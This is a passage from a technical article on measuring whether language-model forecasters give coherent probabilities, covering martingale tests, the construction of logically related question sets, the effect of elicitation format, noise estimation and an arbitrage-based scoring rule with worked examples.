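Good agreement with Bayes' rule can also mean little. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychological experiments with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude. In one of them, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 0 or 1 for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, so a model can match the rule without weighing the evidence against its prior.

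The objection about bad likelihoods is therefore valid but limited. Before outcomes are known, a tester who finds a conflict can report that the model's answers are incoherent, but not that the model updates badly. The conflict still matters to anyone who uses the model's likelihoods for one decision and its posterior for another.

### Testing the martingale property

Martingale tests avoid this objection because they don't use likelihoods. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property in models that learn from examples in a prompt, and found violations on artificial tasks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible, and recorded the probability of each option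 at every step. The model's own answers give it no new information about the world, so its probabilities may change within any one sequence, but their average over many sequences should stay where it started.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the average drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues removed most of the drift by putting five answers from separate sessions into the prompt. They also reduced it by training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

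A model's predictions could settle down without becoming more accurate. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama chose the correct option 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long sequence with no answers supplied at the start. Removing the drift also didn't reliably improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On a set of science questions, the specially trained model had a calibration error of 0.194 with one answer supplied and 0.085 with five, compared with 0.125 for the original model asked directly.

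He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested the property on real forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, along with questions about values and about the acceptance of scientific papers. They had a model reason about each question in steps. A second model read the text and estimated how strongly it favoured "yes" at each point, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

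change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is positive, high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which strengthens the model's initial leaning, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. On the forecasting questions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.076 with no special instructions. With each step of reasoning, a forecast of 0.8 therefore rose by about 0.046 relative to a forecast of 0.2.

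The researchers tried six models with three sets of instructions. All 18 combinations had positive scores on forecasting questions, averaging 0.037, and 51 of 54 scores were positive across all three subjects. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores further from zero tended to go with worse Brier scores.

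The model received no new evidence in these experiments, so the entrenchment came from its own reasoning. Its writing style may also be partly responsible. If a model begins cautiously and states its conclusion at the end, its confidence will appear to grow even if the underlying probability never changed.

The slope M can also miss violations. If every forecast rose by 0.1, the changes would be perfectly predictable, but M would be 0 and only the constant would show the problem. Noise also pushes M downwards, because when a forecast is too high by chance, the next one is likely to be lower, which looks like a correction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the belief from one step earlier to separate the real part of the current belief from the noise.

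The same study uses a second measure, belief movement, to detect forecasts that swing too much. For a yes-or-no question, belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a Bayesian forecaster, this total should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, which is measured as p × (1 − p) for a forecast of p. A forecast that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1 reduces uncertainty by 0.25. One that goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and finally 1 has a total movement of 0.59. This could happen once to a good forecaster, but if the average over many questions is that high, the forecaster is overreacting.

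### Updating on real news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared how models and human forecasters respond to news. They collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item that appeared while the question was open. Each model gave one forecast as of the day the question was posted and another after seeing the headline. The researchers checked whether the model's forecast rose, fell or stayed the same, and whether the Metaculus crowd's forecast did likewise.

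The six models were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Changes in their stated forecasts matched the direction of the crowd's only 22% to 35% of the time, and the researchers found the changes much too small. The method accounts for some of this, because the models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, while any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move. When the crowd went from 40% to 42%, a model could match it only by moving a whole point on its scale. When the researchers asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it alone, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

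When the two larger reasoning models received every news item up to that date instead of only the latest, their agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32% for one and from 34% to 30% for the other.

The crowd is an imperfect standard because its members had read far more than one headline and may have been responding to something else. A tester could use the same pairs to compare each model with itself, by asking what it would forecast if it saw a headline and then showing it that headline in a new session.

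## Writing sets of logically related questions

A tester can apply a check only to questions whose logical relationship is certain. Prediction markets already list some suitable groups, but on most subjects the tester has to write them. The tester starts with a base question, which is an ordinary forecasting question such as whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy before 2028, and adds related questions until a check applies. The resulting group is called a tuple. For example, the Canadian question, its American counterpart, and the question of whether both events will happen form a tuple. Paleka and colleagues produced thousands of tuples, using language models for most of the writing.

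### Base questions

Paleka and colleagues took some of their base questions from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. A coherence test doesn't need outcomes, but they also wanted to compare coherence with accuracy, so they used only questions that had resolved between May and mid-August 2024 and whose original deadline fell in the same period. Without the second condition, the set would have included questions with a 2030 deadline that had already resolved, mostly to yes because the event happened early. More than 500 questions qualified, and 242 of them passed a check by GPT-4o that the title matched the detailed criteria, that the criteria were precise, and that the question was about real events.

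A larger set began with 221 usable questions that language models wrote from 1,019 news articles. News mostly covers things that happened, so most questions written from it have the answer yes. To correct this, the researchers had GPT-4o write variants of each question with one or two details changed. A question about whether India would report a successful winter crop of wheat and rapeseed became one about wheat and sugarcane in Pakistan. This produced 4,763 questions. A model with web access looked up the outcomes, and the researchers discarded the questions it couldn't resolve. They kept 2,621 and used 1,000 of them for the comparison with accuracy.

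GPT-4o also generated questions without a source text. Given six sample questions, a category and tags such as "Brazil" or "NBA", it wrote new titles. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, GPT-4o added the criteria and a date.

Even strict filtering leaves some flawed questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models with web access write 14,073 questions. They used other models to rate each question's quality, clarity and resolvability, removed duplicates, and kept 1,499. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of these and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

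Ambiguity is the most damaging flaw in a question used to test coherence. If the question is whether a country will pass a "significant" AI law, a forecaster may apply a strict standard to it and a loose one to its negation in another session. Trivial questions do little harm, and questions that nobody will be able to resolve may still work.

### Choosing questions to combine

Negation and paraphrase checks need only one base question, but most other checks need two or three. Pairing base questions at random produces questions nobody would ask. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. A forecaster's answer to this may reveal little about how it handles ordinary questions. Unrelated pairs also can't show whether a forecaster takes conditions into account, because ignoring the condition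 is correct when it has no bearing on the outcome.

The researchers therefore had a language model rate 2,000 candidate combinations from 0 to 10, and kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. Before giving a score, the model had to suggest why someone might care about the combination. The instructions gave Donald Trump winning the 2024 election and US growth exceeding 3.5% in 2025 as an example of a good pair, because a president might affect growth. The example of a bad pair was Trump winning and someone breaking the men's deadlift record.

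Some weak pairs remained. One published tuple includes the question of whether the global space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, given that the Democrats win a House majority in 2026. Few people would ask this, even though Congress sets NASA's budget.

### Writing and verifying the combined question

GPT-4o wrote the title and criteria of each combined question, while a program set its resolution date to the latest date among the base questions. The forecaster sees the combined question on its own, so the new criteria must keep every detail of the originals. Suppose P has a 2027 deadline and Q has a 2029 deadline. The combined question may stay open until 2029, but P must still happen by 2027. If the criteria give both events the later deadline, "P and Q" becomes easier to satisfy, and a correct forecast for it could be higher than the forecast for P.

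"Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between P and Q, so Paleka and colleagues told the model to ask instead whether either of the following would occur.

A simpler method would be to copy both base questions in full and state how to combine them. This would preserve every detail, but the researchers feared that forecasters would treat such an unnatural format differently from real questions. The format might also lead a forecaster to estimate each part separately and combine the results, which it might not do with a natural question. The researchers also wanted the tuples to suit a future AI grader that would judge whether a group of forecasts makes sense together. However, rewriting the questions in natural wording can go wrong, and the researchers thought that only the newest models of 2024 could do it.

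Another model call then rejected tuples whose questions didn't have the intended relationship. In an implication check, P must guarantee Q without further assumptions. In an example from the instructions, P is that at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and Q is that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. This pair fails because P guarantees Q only if the world has at least 6 billion people. The verifying model also had to reject a Q that restated P in vaguer terms. Loosening a numerical threshold is a safer way to write Q, since an epidemic that infects more than 15 people per 100,000 within two weeks also infects more than 10 per 100,000.

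### A test set for 2028

Paleka and colleagues used the same pipeline to build a long-term test from 900 invented questions. They told the model that the date was 1 October 2024 so that it wouldn't generate questions about events that were already over but too recent for its training data. The questions include whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028 and whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row. The 900 questions supply 300 tuples for each of the ten checks, 3,000 in total.

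The set has no answers to leak, but a developer could still train a model to be coherent on these particular questions. The researchers therefore suggest keeping part of any future set secret.

Long-term sets also become weaker tests as some of their questions resolve. Americans voted for the House in November 2026, so a well-informed forecaster now gives a Democratic majority a probability of 0 or 1. In the space industry tuple, the law of total probability then only requires the revenue forecast to match the conditional forecast whose condition came true.

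### Violations caused by the tester

The verifying models miss some errors. In the SpaceX question as Paleka and colleagues publish it, the deadline in the title is "before 2030", but the criteria allow a landing up to 31 December 2030. A model that takes the deadline from the title will write a faulty negation.

Suppose a forecaster follows the criteria and has a coherent view of what could happen. It gives a 5% chance that people land and go outside before 2030, and a 10% chance that they first do so during 2030. It gives 5% to a landing by the end of 2030 after which nobody goes outside, 5% to a failed attempt, and 75% to no attempt. It then forecasts 0.15 for P and 0.85 for a correct negation.

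| Negation as the tester writes it | Error | Correct forecast | Total with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody lands and goes outside by the end of 2030 | None | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Nobody lands and goes outside before 2030 | Different deadline | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Nobody lands by the end of 2030 | Omits a landing after which nobody goes outside | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Nobody lands and goes outside by the end of 2030; void if there is no attempt | Void outcome that P doesn't have | 0.40 | 0.55 |

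The forecast in the last row is 0.40 because the forecaster considers only the 25% of cases with an attempt, and P fails in 10 of those 25 percentage points. Every forecast in the table correctly answers the question asked, so the tester is responsible for all the violations. The violation caused by the missing case is within the researchers' tolerance, but those caused by the wrong deadline and the void outcome exceed it.

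The wrong deadline also rewards bad forecasters. One that ignored dates might answer 0.15 and 0.85 and pass, while the forecaster that read the question carefully fails.

A subtler error comes from rules about missing information. The Indian crop question resolves to no if there isn't enough data to decide it. If a model copies that rule into the negation, a lack of data makes both questions resolve to no. A forecaster that gives this a 10% chance should then give the two questions probabilities that add up to 0.9. To avoid the problem, the negation must resolve to yes when data is missing, or both questions must become void. If both become void, the forecaster excludes the same cases from both answers, so its two probabilities should still add up to 1.

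Missing data voids enough questions to matter. An expert checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had generated and found that three were void because the permitted sources didn't have the data. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data from being collected. The researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions are void for this reason, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus.

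### Building around one question

Yuan and colleagues avoid the pairing problem by deriving every related question from a single base question. Their 1,587 test questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new questions drawn from prediction markets and statistical databases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the related questions. If the base question is whether a candidate will win by at least 5% of the vote, the model could write the following:

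- The negation asks whether the candidate will fail to win by at least 5%.
- A partition adds a win by less than 5% and no win at all.
- A nested series adds a win by at least 10% and a win by at least 1%.

Each cluster consisted of a base question and its related questions, about seven questions on average, and the clusters contained 11,472 questions in total. Every question in a cluster is about the same subject, so the tester doesn't have to filter out irrelevant pairs. Some questions also don't need to be resolved separately, because the base question's outcome determines the outcome of its negation, and a win by 6% settles the question about winning by at least 1%. However, the clusters contain no conditional questions or combinations of separate events, so they can't be used to test whether a forecaster is consistent about how two events are connected.

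Paleka and colleagues also tried starting from a single question, generating related base questions and combining them with the original. This allows conditional checks and suits someone who wants to know how coherent a forecaster is on one question that matters to them.

A language model acting as judge approved 1,580 of the 1,581 negations that Yuan and colleagues submitted and 1,562 of the 1,587 nested series, but only 369 of the 404 partitions. Partitions are harder to write because they can easily miss a possible outcome. For example, a partition into "wins by more than 5%", "wins by less than 5%" and "doesn't win" leaves out a win by exactly 5%.

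### Estimating the error rate

To estimate how many faulty groups the judge had missed, Yuan and colleagues read 50 approved groups of each type and found no faults. The true fault rate could still be above zero. If a share p of the groups were faulty, the chance of drawing 50 sound ones would be (1 − p)^50, which equals 5% when p is 5.82%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate for each type is at most 5.82%. Pooling all 150 groups lowers the limit to 1.98%, assuming the three types are equally common. A tester who wanted a limit of 1% would have to read about 300 groups without finding a fault.

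These limits assume that the reader notices every fault, and a mismatch between a title and its criteria is easy to overlook.

The effect on a forecaster's score depends on how coherent the forecaster is. If a share e of the tuples is faulty,

measured failure rate = (1 − e) × r + e × f

where r is the forecaster's failure rate on sound tuples and f is its failure rate on faulty ones. Suppose 5% of the tuples are faulty and the forecaster fails all of those. If it fails half of the sound tuples, its measured rate is 52.5%, which is close to the truth. If it fails only 2% of them, its measured rate is 6.9%, more than three times too high.

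Errors of this size could change how a tester interprets results. On the 2028 set, a version of GPT-4o that reasoned before answering failed 49% of negation checks and 7% of implication checks. If 5% of the tuples for each check were faulty and the model failed all of them, its failure rates on the sound tuples would be about 46% and 2%. Faulty tuples would then account for most of the implication failures but only about a tenth of the negation failures.

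A tester with little time should read the tuples with the largest violations first. If several good forecasters fail the same tuple in the same direction, the questions may well be faulty, although biases shared by language models can also cause this. If the tuple is faulty, the tester should remove it from the results of every forecaster, including those that passed it.

### Events with known logic

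Andrews and Sarkar avoid faulty tuples by defining events whose relationships follow from arithmetic. They divide a stock's daily return by the standard deviation of its previous 60 daily returns and sort the result into one of four non-overlapping bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. An event is any selection of bins, such as "below 0" or "outside the range from −1 to 1". Of the 16 possible selections, excluding the impossible event (no bins) and the certain one (all four) leaves 14 events for one day.

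They extend this to up to four days. For each pair of days, they divide the bins into two groups in six ways: up or down, extreme or middle, and each of the four bins against the rest. Each division gives four combinations over the two days, such as up on Monday and down on Tuesday, so every pair of days adds 24 events. For sets of three or four days, they also add every sequence of ups and downs.

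| Days covered | Possible outcomes | Events in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 52 |
| 3 | 64 | 122 |
| 4 | 256 | 248 |

Each panel contains all the events in the smaller panels. A program can list which outcomes belong to each event, so nobody has to judge whether one question is the negation of another. The wording is also mechanical. One question is whether the return "falls in" a bin, and its negation is whether it "does not fall" there.

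Void outcomes can affect even these events. For some questions, Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, by which time the company might no longer be listed. A delisted company's return would fall in none of the four bins, so a sensible forecaster's probabilities for them would add up to less than 1. The researchers therefore told the models to assume in every answer that the stock was still trading.

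When the logic is exact, a tester can also vary how events are related while keeping their number fixed. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events about two stocks, A and B. Every set included the four bins for stock A. In a "linked" set, the other four events combined a single A bin with each of B's bins, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that A bin. In a "dispersed" set, each of the other four events combined a different A bin with a B bin, so its probability only had to be no higher than that of its A bin. The linked sets revealed more incoherence, so a tester finds more by adding all the questions that make up a sum than by adding the same number of questions spread across different bins.

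This precision limits the questions to a narrow subject. Few people ask whether a stock's return, measured in standard deviations, will fall between −1 and 0. The questions also don't require a forecaster to interpret long criteria or consider how a law in one country might affect another. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that their results provide no direct evidence about other subjects. Natural questions cover what people want to know, but a violation counts against the forecaster only if the tuple is sound. If a forecaster does well on stock returns and badly on natural questions, a tester should read the failed tuples before concluding that it reasons less coherently about politics than about markets.

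## How the way of asking changes the measured coherence

A forecaster's coherence score depends on how the tester asks the questions as well as which questions they ask. The tester can put each question in a separate session with no memory of the others (independent elicitation) or put several in one session or one prompt (joint elicitation). The model may reason before answering or answer directly. It can write out a probability, to any number of decimals, or the tester can calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. The tester must also choose whether to use one answer or average several, and what background information to supply.

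### Experiments with one model

Andrews and Sarkar varied several of these settings for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. They asked about the 14 one-day events for 100 combinations of a stock and a date, normally with each question in its own session, and ran everything five times. The guaranteed profit, their measure of incoherence, averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked and reached 1 cent or more for 6 of the 100 combinations. Rounding to four decimals could account for at most 0.005 cents.

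| Change to the usual method | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite in one prompt | Lower |
| Two loosely related events in one prompt | Higher |
| All 14 events in one prompt | Close to zero |
| Past returns in each bin counted for the model | Lower |
| A forecasting procedure prescribed | Much higher |
| Company named | Slightly higher |
| Company named and a news headline added | Much higher |
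| Five answers averaged | Slightly lower |

Asking questions together improves coherence when the answer to one restricts the answer to another, but the loosely related pairs reduced it. With all 14 events shown together, the remaining profit was about what rounding alone would produce.

One especially incoherent set of answers suggests where some of the errors come from. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Multiplied by 60, the three probabilities are 24, 23 and 49, which look like counts of days in the 60-day history that the prompt supplied, with at least one miscount. Supplying the counts would prevent such mistakes. The prescribed procedure told the model to count the days itself and then adjust the result using its judgment, and separate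 sessions could adjust it differently. They could also judge a headline differently. Andrews and Sarkar did not test these explanations.

Extra material in the prompt could affect coherence even when the question wasn't about it. Forecasts for one stock became less coherent when the prompt also showed a second stock's returns. A good score on a bare prompt is therefore weak evidence of how coherent the same model will be after reading ten news articles.

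### Irrelevant remarks

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the seven notes they tried significantly increased incoherence, including one in which the requester only mentioned having had coffee that morning. The largest increases came when the requester mentioned feeling optimistic or wrote "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Some increases were about tenfold, which would raise the guaranteed profit from 0.2 cents to about 2 cents.

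The same note accompanied all 14 questions, so a change in the model's overall outlook would not explain the result. A forecaster that became more optimistic about a stock would raise the probability of a gain and lower the probability of a loss by the same amount. If every answer instead moves a tenth of the way towards 0.70, an event at 0.40 rises to 0.43 and its opposite rises from 0.60 to 0.61, so the two add up to 1.04. The optimistic note may have had a similar effect if the model took it to be about whichever event the question named.

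Users often write such remarks, which vary from user to user. A tester who leaves them out measures coherence under favourable conditions.

### Separate and shared conversations

Filbry and colleagues compared independent and joint elicitation on ForecastBench-based questions about real events. They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each. A scenario consisted of an event and its negation, two wordings of one event, or a series of six thresholds. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that doesn't reason before answering.

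When each question had its own conversation, a Dutch book was possible in more than 50% of scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. The researchers then asked each scenario's questions in a single conversation, with the earlier answers visible. Violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma, and they fell markedly for Qwen.

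The samples are small. A model that fails five of ten scenarios could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, at 95% confidence. With one failure in 30, the true rate could be as high as 17%, so the results don't show that Gemma is more coherent than Gemini. The fall in failure rates from over half to a tenth or less is much harder to attribute to chance.

Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation as a violation, however small, but rounding doesn't explain the violations. A forecaster that rounds to the nearest 5% turns 62% and 38% into 60% and 40%, which still add up to 100%, and rounding can't reverse the order of the probabilities for two thresholds. Rounding matters more for partitions with more outcomes. Three candidates at 33.3% each would become 35% each, which adds up to 105%.

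At least one pair of questions is a doubtful test of coherence. One question is whether federal courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots, and the other is whether they will "strike down" them. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" could be coherent. Gemini's answers of 30% and 35% are still incoherent, because striking down a rule also blocks it.

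### What each format measures

Independent elicitation tests whether answers given in isolation could all come from one stable set of beliefs. In a shared conversation, the model can work out later answers from earlier ones. Suppose it first gives 35% for a blockade of Taiwan. It can then get 65% for no blockade by subtraction, without reconsidering the question. If the tester instead asks about no blockade first and gets 88%, the model can answer 12% for a blockade. Both conversations are coherent, but the probability of a blockade is 35% in one and 12% in the other. A tester who uses shared conversations should therefore run them in more than one order and compare the answers.

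Filbry and colleagues similarly interpret their results as showing that the models could apply elementary rules of probability when given the numbers, but had no common set of beliefs to draw on across separate conversations.

Asking for answers jointly can also make them more coherent but less consistent with the evidence. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models two points on an unknown curve and partial information about its type. They asked for the curve's height at other places, either one per session or all in a single answer. The joint answers formed more coherent curves, but fewer of the predicted points were possible given the two known ones. The models wrote each value after seeing the values before it, so an early error could affect the rest. A warning that many curves would fit the two points made the independent answers more varied, as it should have, but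 had much less effect on the joint answers.

These models answered without reasoning, and their task was not forecasting events. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports an experiment that suggests the opposite, using questions about dice, for which the correct probabilities are known. When Google's Gemma 2 9B answered each question separately, its mean squared error was 0.093. When it received an event and its opposite in one prompt and could reason first, the error fell to 0.07 and the coherence violations almost disappeared. The experiment changed the pairing and the reasoning together, so the improvement in accuracy may have come from either.

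Some systems are no more coherent when related questions arrive in one request. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text, with ten related questions about each of 160 texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, whether the questions arrived in one request or in ten. Asking questions together can help only if the system uses its work on one question when it answers another.

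The right format depends on how people will use the forecaster. If members of the public ask a chatbot related questions on different days, or a company's software requests one probability at a time, independent elicitation reproduces those conditions, which is why Andrews and Sarkar chose it. Joint elicitation suits an analyst who wants a full set of scenarios for one report, where contradictory numbers would appear on the same page. Independent elicitation is more informative about how well a forecaster understands a subject, since a model in a shared conversation can make its probabilities coherent using only arithmetic.

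### How the tester obtains the number

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, obtaining its probabilities in two ways. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the totals for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.122. When the researchers calculated the probabilities from the model's next-word preferences, the average difference was 0.293. The average total was above 1 for the written probabilities (1.05) and below 1 for the calculated ones (0.74). The results differed more between these two methods than between Qwen and Jev when both models wrote out their probabilities.

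The smaller figure may understate the model's incoherence, because a coarse scale can hide it. About 70% of the written answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. These add up to 1, so the model could pass a negation check merely by rating an outcome likely and its negation unlikely, or the reverse.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with confidence in answers to two-step factual questions. Under the product rule, a model's confidence in the whole answer should equal the product of its confidences in the two steps. When a Qwen model stated its confidence, it missed this rule by only 0.060 on average, but it nearly always stated a confidence close to 1, which fits the rule because 1 × 1 = 1. When the researchers instead measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, the model missed the rule by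 0.257.

Asking a model to reason can improve its coherence on one kind of check but not another. When Matta and colleagues told Meta's Llama 3 8B to think step by step, its average deviation from the product rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144, but the average difference between its confidence for two wordings of the same question fell only from 0.498 to 0.488.

The list of permitted answers also affects measured coherence. When Li and colleagues asked Jev separately whether each of three labels applied to a text, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. They always added up to 1 when Jev had to choose among the three labels, because that format forces them to. A tester who wants to check a partition must therefore ask about its members one by one. Changing the list can also create a contradiction. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), Jev gave a probability of 0.83 to the category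 "distance" when choosing from 50 narrow categories, but only 0.71 to the broader category "numeric", which includes distance, when asked about it separately.

### Noise and systematic incoherence

A violation can come from chance variation between runs or from a persistent tendency, and repeated sampling helps to separate them. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and estimated a noise floor, which is the average violation that a coherent forecaster with the same amount of noise would show. If T₁ and T₂ are the totals for a negation pair on the two runs,

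noise floor = average of |T₁ − T₂| / √2

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.62 and 0.41 on the first run, and 0.60 and 0.42 on the second. The totals are 1.03 and 1.02, so this pair contributes 0.01 / √2, or about 0.007, to the noise floor. The formula divides by √2 because the difference between two noisy totals varies √2 times as much as one total. Any persistent error is the same in both totals, so it cancels out in the difference. Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its violation of 0.064. Averaging the two runs only reduced the violation to 0.063, so most of it was systematic.

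Andrews and Sarkar also found that averaging helped little. For GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of the answers were identical on all five runs, and they conclude that randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence. The small effect of averaging is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because averaging removes only errors that cancel each other. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.30 and 0.70 to a negation pair on four runs but, by chance, 0.35 and 0.70 on the fifth. The average violation across the five runs is 0.01. The averaged forecasts, 0.31 and 0.70, also miss by 0.01, so averaging does not reduce the violation even though the error was random.

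Rare slips could therefore explain much of the result. With 14 questions for each stock and date, varying answers on a random 5% of questions would affect about half of the 100 combinations. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.1 cents for 48 of the 100. Scoring the median of the five answers would help test this explanation, because the median removes the effect of a single slip. In the example, the medians are 0.30 and 0.70.

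Violations that persistently go in one direction also suggest a systematic cause. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four models about 24 pairs of future events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. Errors that are equally likely to go up or down should roughly cancel over many pairs. Instead, the size of the average deviation depended on the form of the rule. It was larger for rules with more forecasts on one side than on the other, such as F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(not-P and Q). Hedging towards 50% would produce this pattern.

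Noise can look like such a tendency, though. A forecast that should be 0.02 can be too high by 0.10 but not too low by 0.10, so random errors raise its average. Zhu and Griffiths found that their results were compatible with either noise or a prior that pulls answers towards the middle. They also found that repeated answers varied most when their average was near 0.5, so questions in that range need the most repetitions.

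### A protocol to fix and report

A tester should fix the settings before seeing any forecasts, because trying several and reporting one makes it easy to obtain almost any score. For a forecaster that people will consult in separate sessions, a reasonable protocol is as follows:

- Ask each question in a new session, in random order, and finish before the news can change the correct answers.
- Use the prompt, background and reasoning setting that users will have. If the forecaster searches the web, either give every question in a tuple the same saved results, which tests the reasoning, or let each session search for itself, which tests the whole system.
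- Have the model write its probability to four decimals, and report how often it uses its most common values.
- Ask every question five times. Report the average violation of single runs, the violation of the median answers, and the noise floor.
- Repeat part of the test with irrelevant remarks that differ from question to question, and part of it in shared conversations with the questions in two different orders.
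- Publish the exact prompts, the model version, the sampling settings, and the rule for replacing failed answers. Andrews and Sarkar had to repeat 4,114 of 345,500 requests to GPT-OSS-120B, mostly because of rate limits and provider errors.

A tester comparing forecasters should question each one in at least two ways. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models but varied the way of asking for only one, and they note that asking differently might have changed the ranking.

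## Scoring one violation: the arbitrage and frequentist metrics

After collecting the forecasts, the tester must decide how serious each violation is. The obvious measure is the raw gap, or how far the forecasts are from satisfying the rule. Fluri and colleagues mostly used scores proportional to this gap, and Yuan and colleagues squared it to measure negation errors.

Paleka and colleagues object that the raw gap can be the same for very different errors. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation add up to 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1. The first pair puts the chance that the event won't happen at 50% and 60%. The second puts it at 11% and 1%, so an insurer covering that risk would charge eleven times as much on one answer as on the other. Raw gaps from different checks are also hard to combine, because small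 errors have more chances to add up in a rule that involves four forecasts than in one that involves two. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose two other scores, the arbitrage metric and the frequentist metric.

### A market maker that moves its prices

The arbitrage metric is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. In the earlier Dutch books, the forecaster's prices stayed fixed, so a trader who made 20 cents on one pair of tickets could make $20 on a hundred pairs. The profit needs a limit to serve as a score. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake, but for a single negation pair the score is then just half the raw gap, or 5 cents per dollar staked in both of the cases above. Paleka and colleagues instead let the prices move against the trader.

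Their pricing rule comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market in which anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. Each participant receives a payment based on how well the new probability turns out, and pays off the previous participant in the same way. In the logarithmic version with a subsidy of $1, someone who moves the probability from p₀ to p receives

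log p − log p₀ if the event happens

log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't

where log is the natural logarithm. A trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 18 cents if the event happens and loses 22 cents if it doesn't. This is the same as paying 22 cents for about 0.41 of a $1 ticket. The average price is 55 cents per ticket because the price climbs from 50 to 60 cents during the purchase.

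Hanson points out that traders cannot make unlimited profits from such a market maker. As a group, they can make only what one person would have earned by moving the price straight to its final value. According to *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), a market maker that opens with equal probabilities for N outcomes can lose at most log N times the subsidy. With a $1 subsidy, that is 69 cents for a yes-or-no question. The loss can be larger if the opening price is extreme, up to $4.61 if the market maker opens at 0.01 and the event happens.

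### Two wordings of one question

The paraphrase check is the easiest case to work through. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to one wording of a question and 0.4 to another. A trader moves both prices to the same value p. If the event happens, the trader's profit is

log(p / 0.7) + log(p / 0.4) = 2 log p − log 0.28

and if it doesn't, the profit is

log((1 − p) / 0.3) + log((1 − p) / 0.6) = 2 log(1 − p) − log 0.18

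The first expression is positive if p is above √0.28, or 0.529. The second is positive if 1 − p is above √0.18, or 0.424, which means that p is below 0.576. Any price between 0.529 and 0.576 therefore makes money whatever happens. Raising p increases the profit if the event happens and reduces it if the event doesn't, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. That is at

p = 0.529 / (0.529 + 0.424) = 0.555

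| Outcome | Wording that opened at 0.7 | Wording that opened at 0.4 | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −$0.2321 | +$0.3275 | +$0.0954 |
| Event doesn't happen | +$0.3943 | −$0.2989 | +$0.0954 |

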